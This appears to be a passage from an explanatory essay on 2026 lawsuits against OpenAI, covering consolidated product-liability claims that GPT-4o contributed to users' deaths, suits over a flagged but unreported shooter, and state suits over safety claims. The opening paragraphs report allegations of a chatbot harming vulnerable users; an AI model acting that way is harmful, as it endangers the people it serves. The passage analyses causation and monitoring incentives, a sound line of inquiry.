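The court hasn't yet decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In February 2026, a judge grouped the case with others against OpenAI. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side, the cases raise common questions about whether GPT-4o was a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among eight of the original cases. A finding that GPT-4o was defective could matter to all the cases, but each family would still have to show that the defect caused its own loss.

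By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A lawsuit begins only after a family has found the conversations, suspected a connection and hired a lawyer. News about the first cases probably led more families to take these steps, so the number of cases could nearly triple without harm rising as much.

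### When the company could have stepped in

Other cases concern an intervention that OpenAI didn't make. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven lawsuits. The families say OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities, who could have prevented the attack.

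To prove that a report would have made the difference, the families need to show that several steps would all have succeeded. Suppose a report had an 80% chance of reaching the right officers, who had a 70% chance of acting on it, and their action had an 80% chance of stopping the attack. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only about 45%, so the report would probably not have prevented the attack. But reporting 100 people who were planning such attacks would prevent about 45 attacks. A safeguard can therefore be well worth having even if nobody could prove in any single case that its absence caused the harm.

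The policy's value would also depend on how many harmless people OpenAI reported to the police, which the lawsuits don't measure. In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have found a way to sue that may avoid much of this difficulty. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often sue over a misleading claim without proving that the product caused a particular injury. It would instead have to show that OpenAI's statements didn't match what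 the product did, which makes the company's own tests and monitoring important evidence.

Companies have a reason not to look too closely for risks in their own systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators and plaintiffs a guide to them, and that a risk it knew about but didn't address can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. The Tumbler Ridge families' case relies on a flag that exists only because OpenAI was monitoring for violence. Without any monitoring, the families would have had less to use in court, but the company would also have had no chance to warn anyone.
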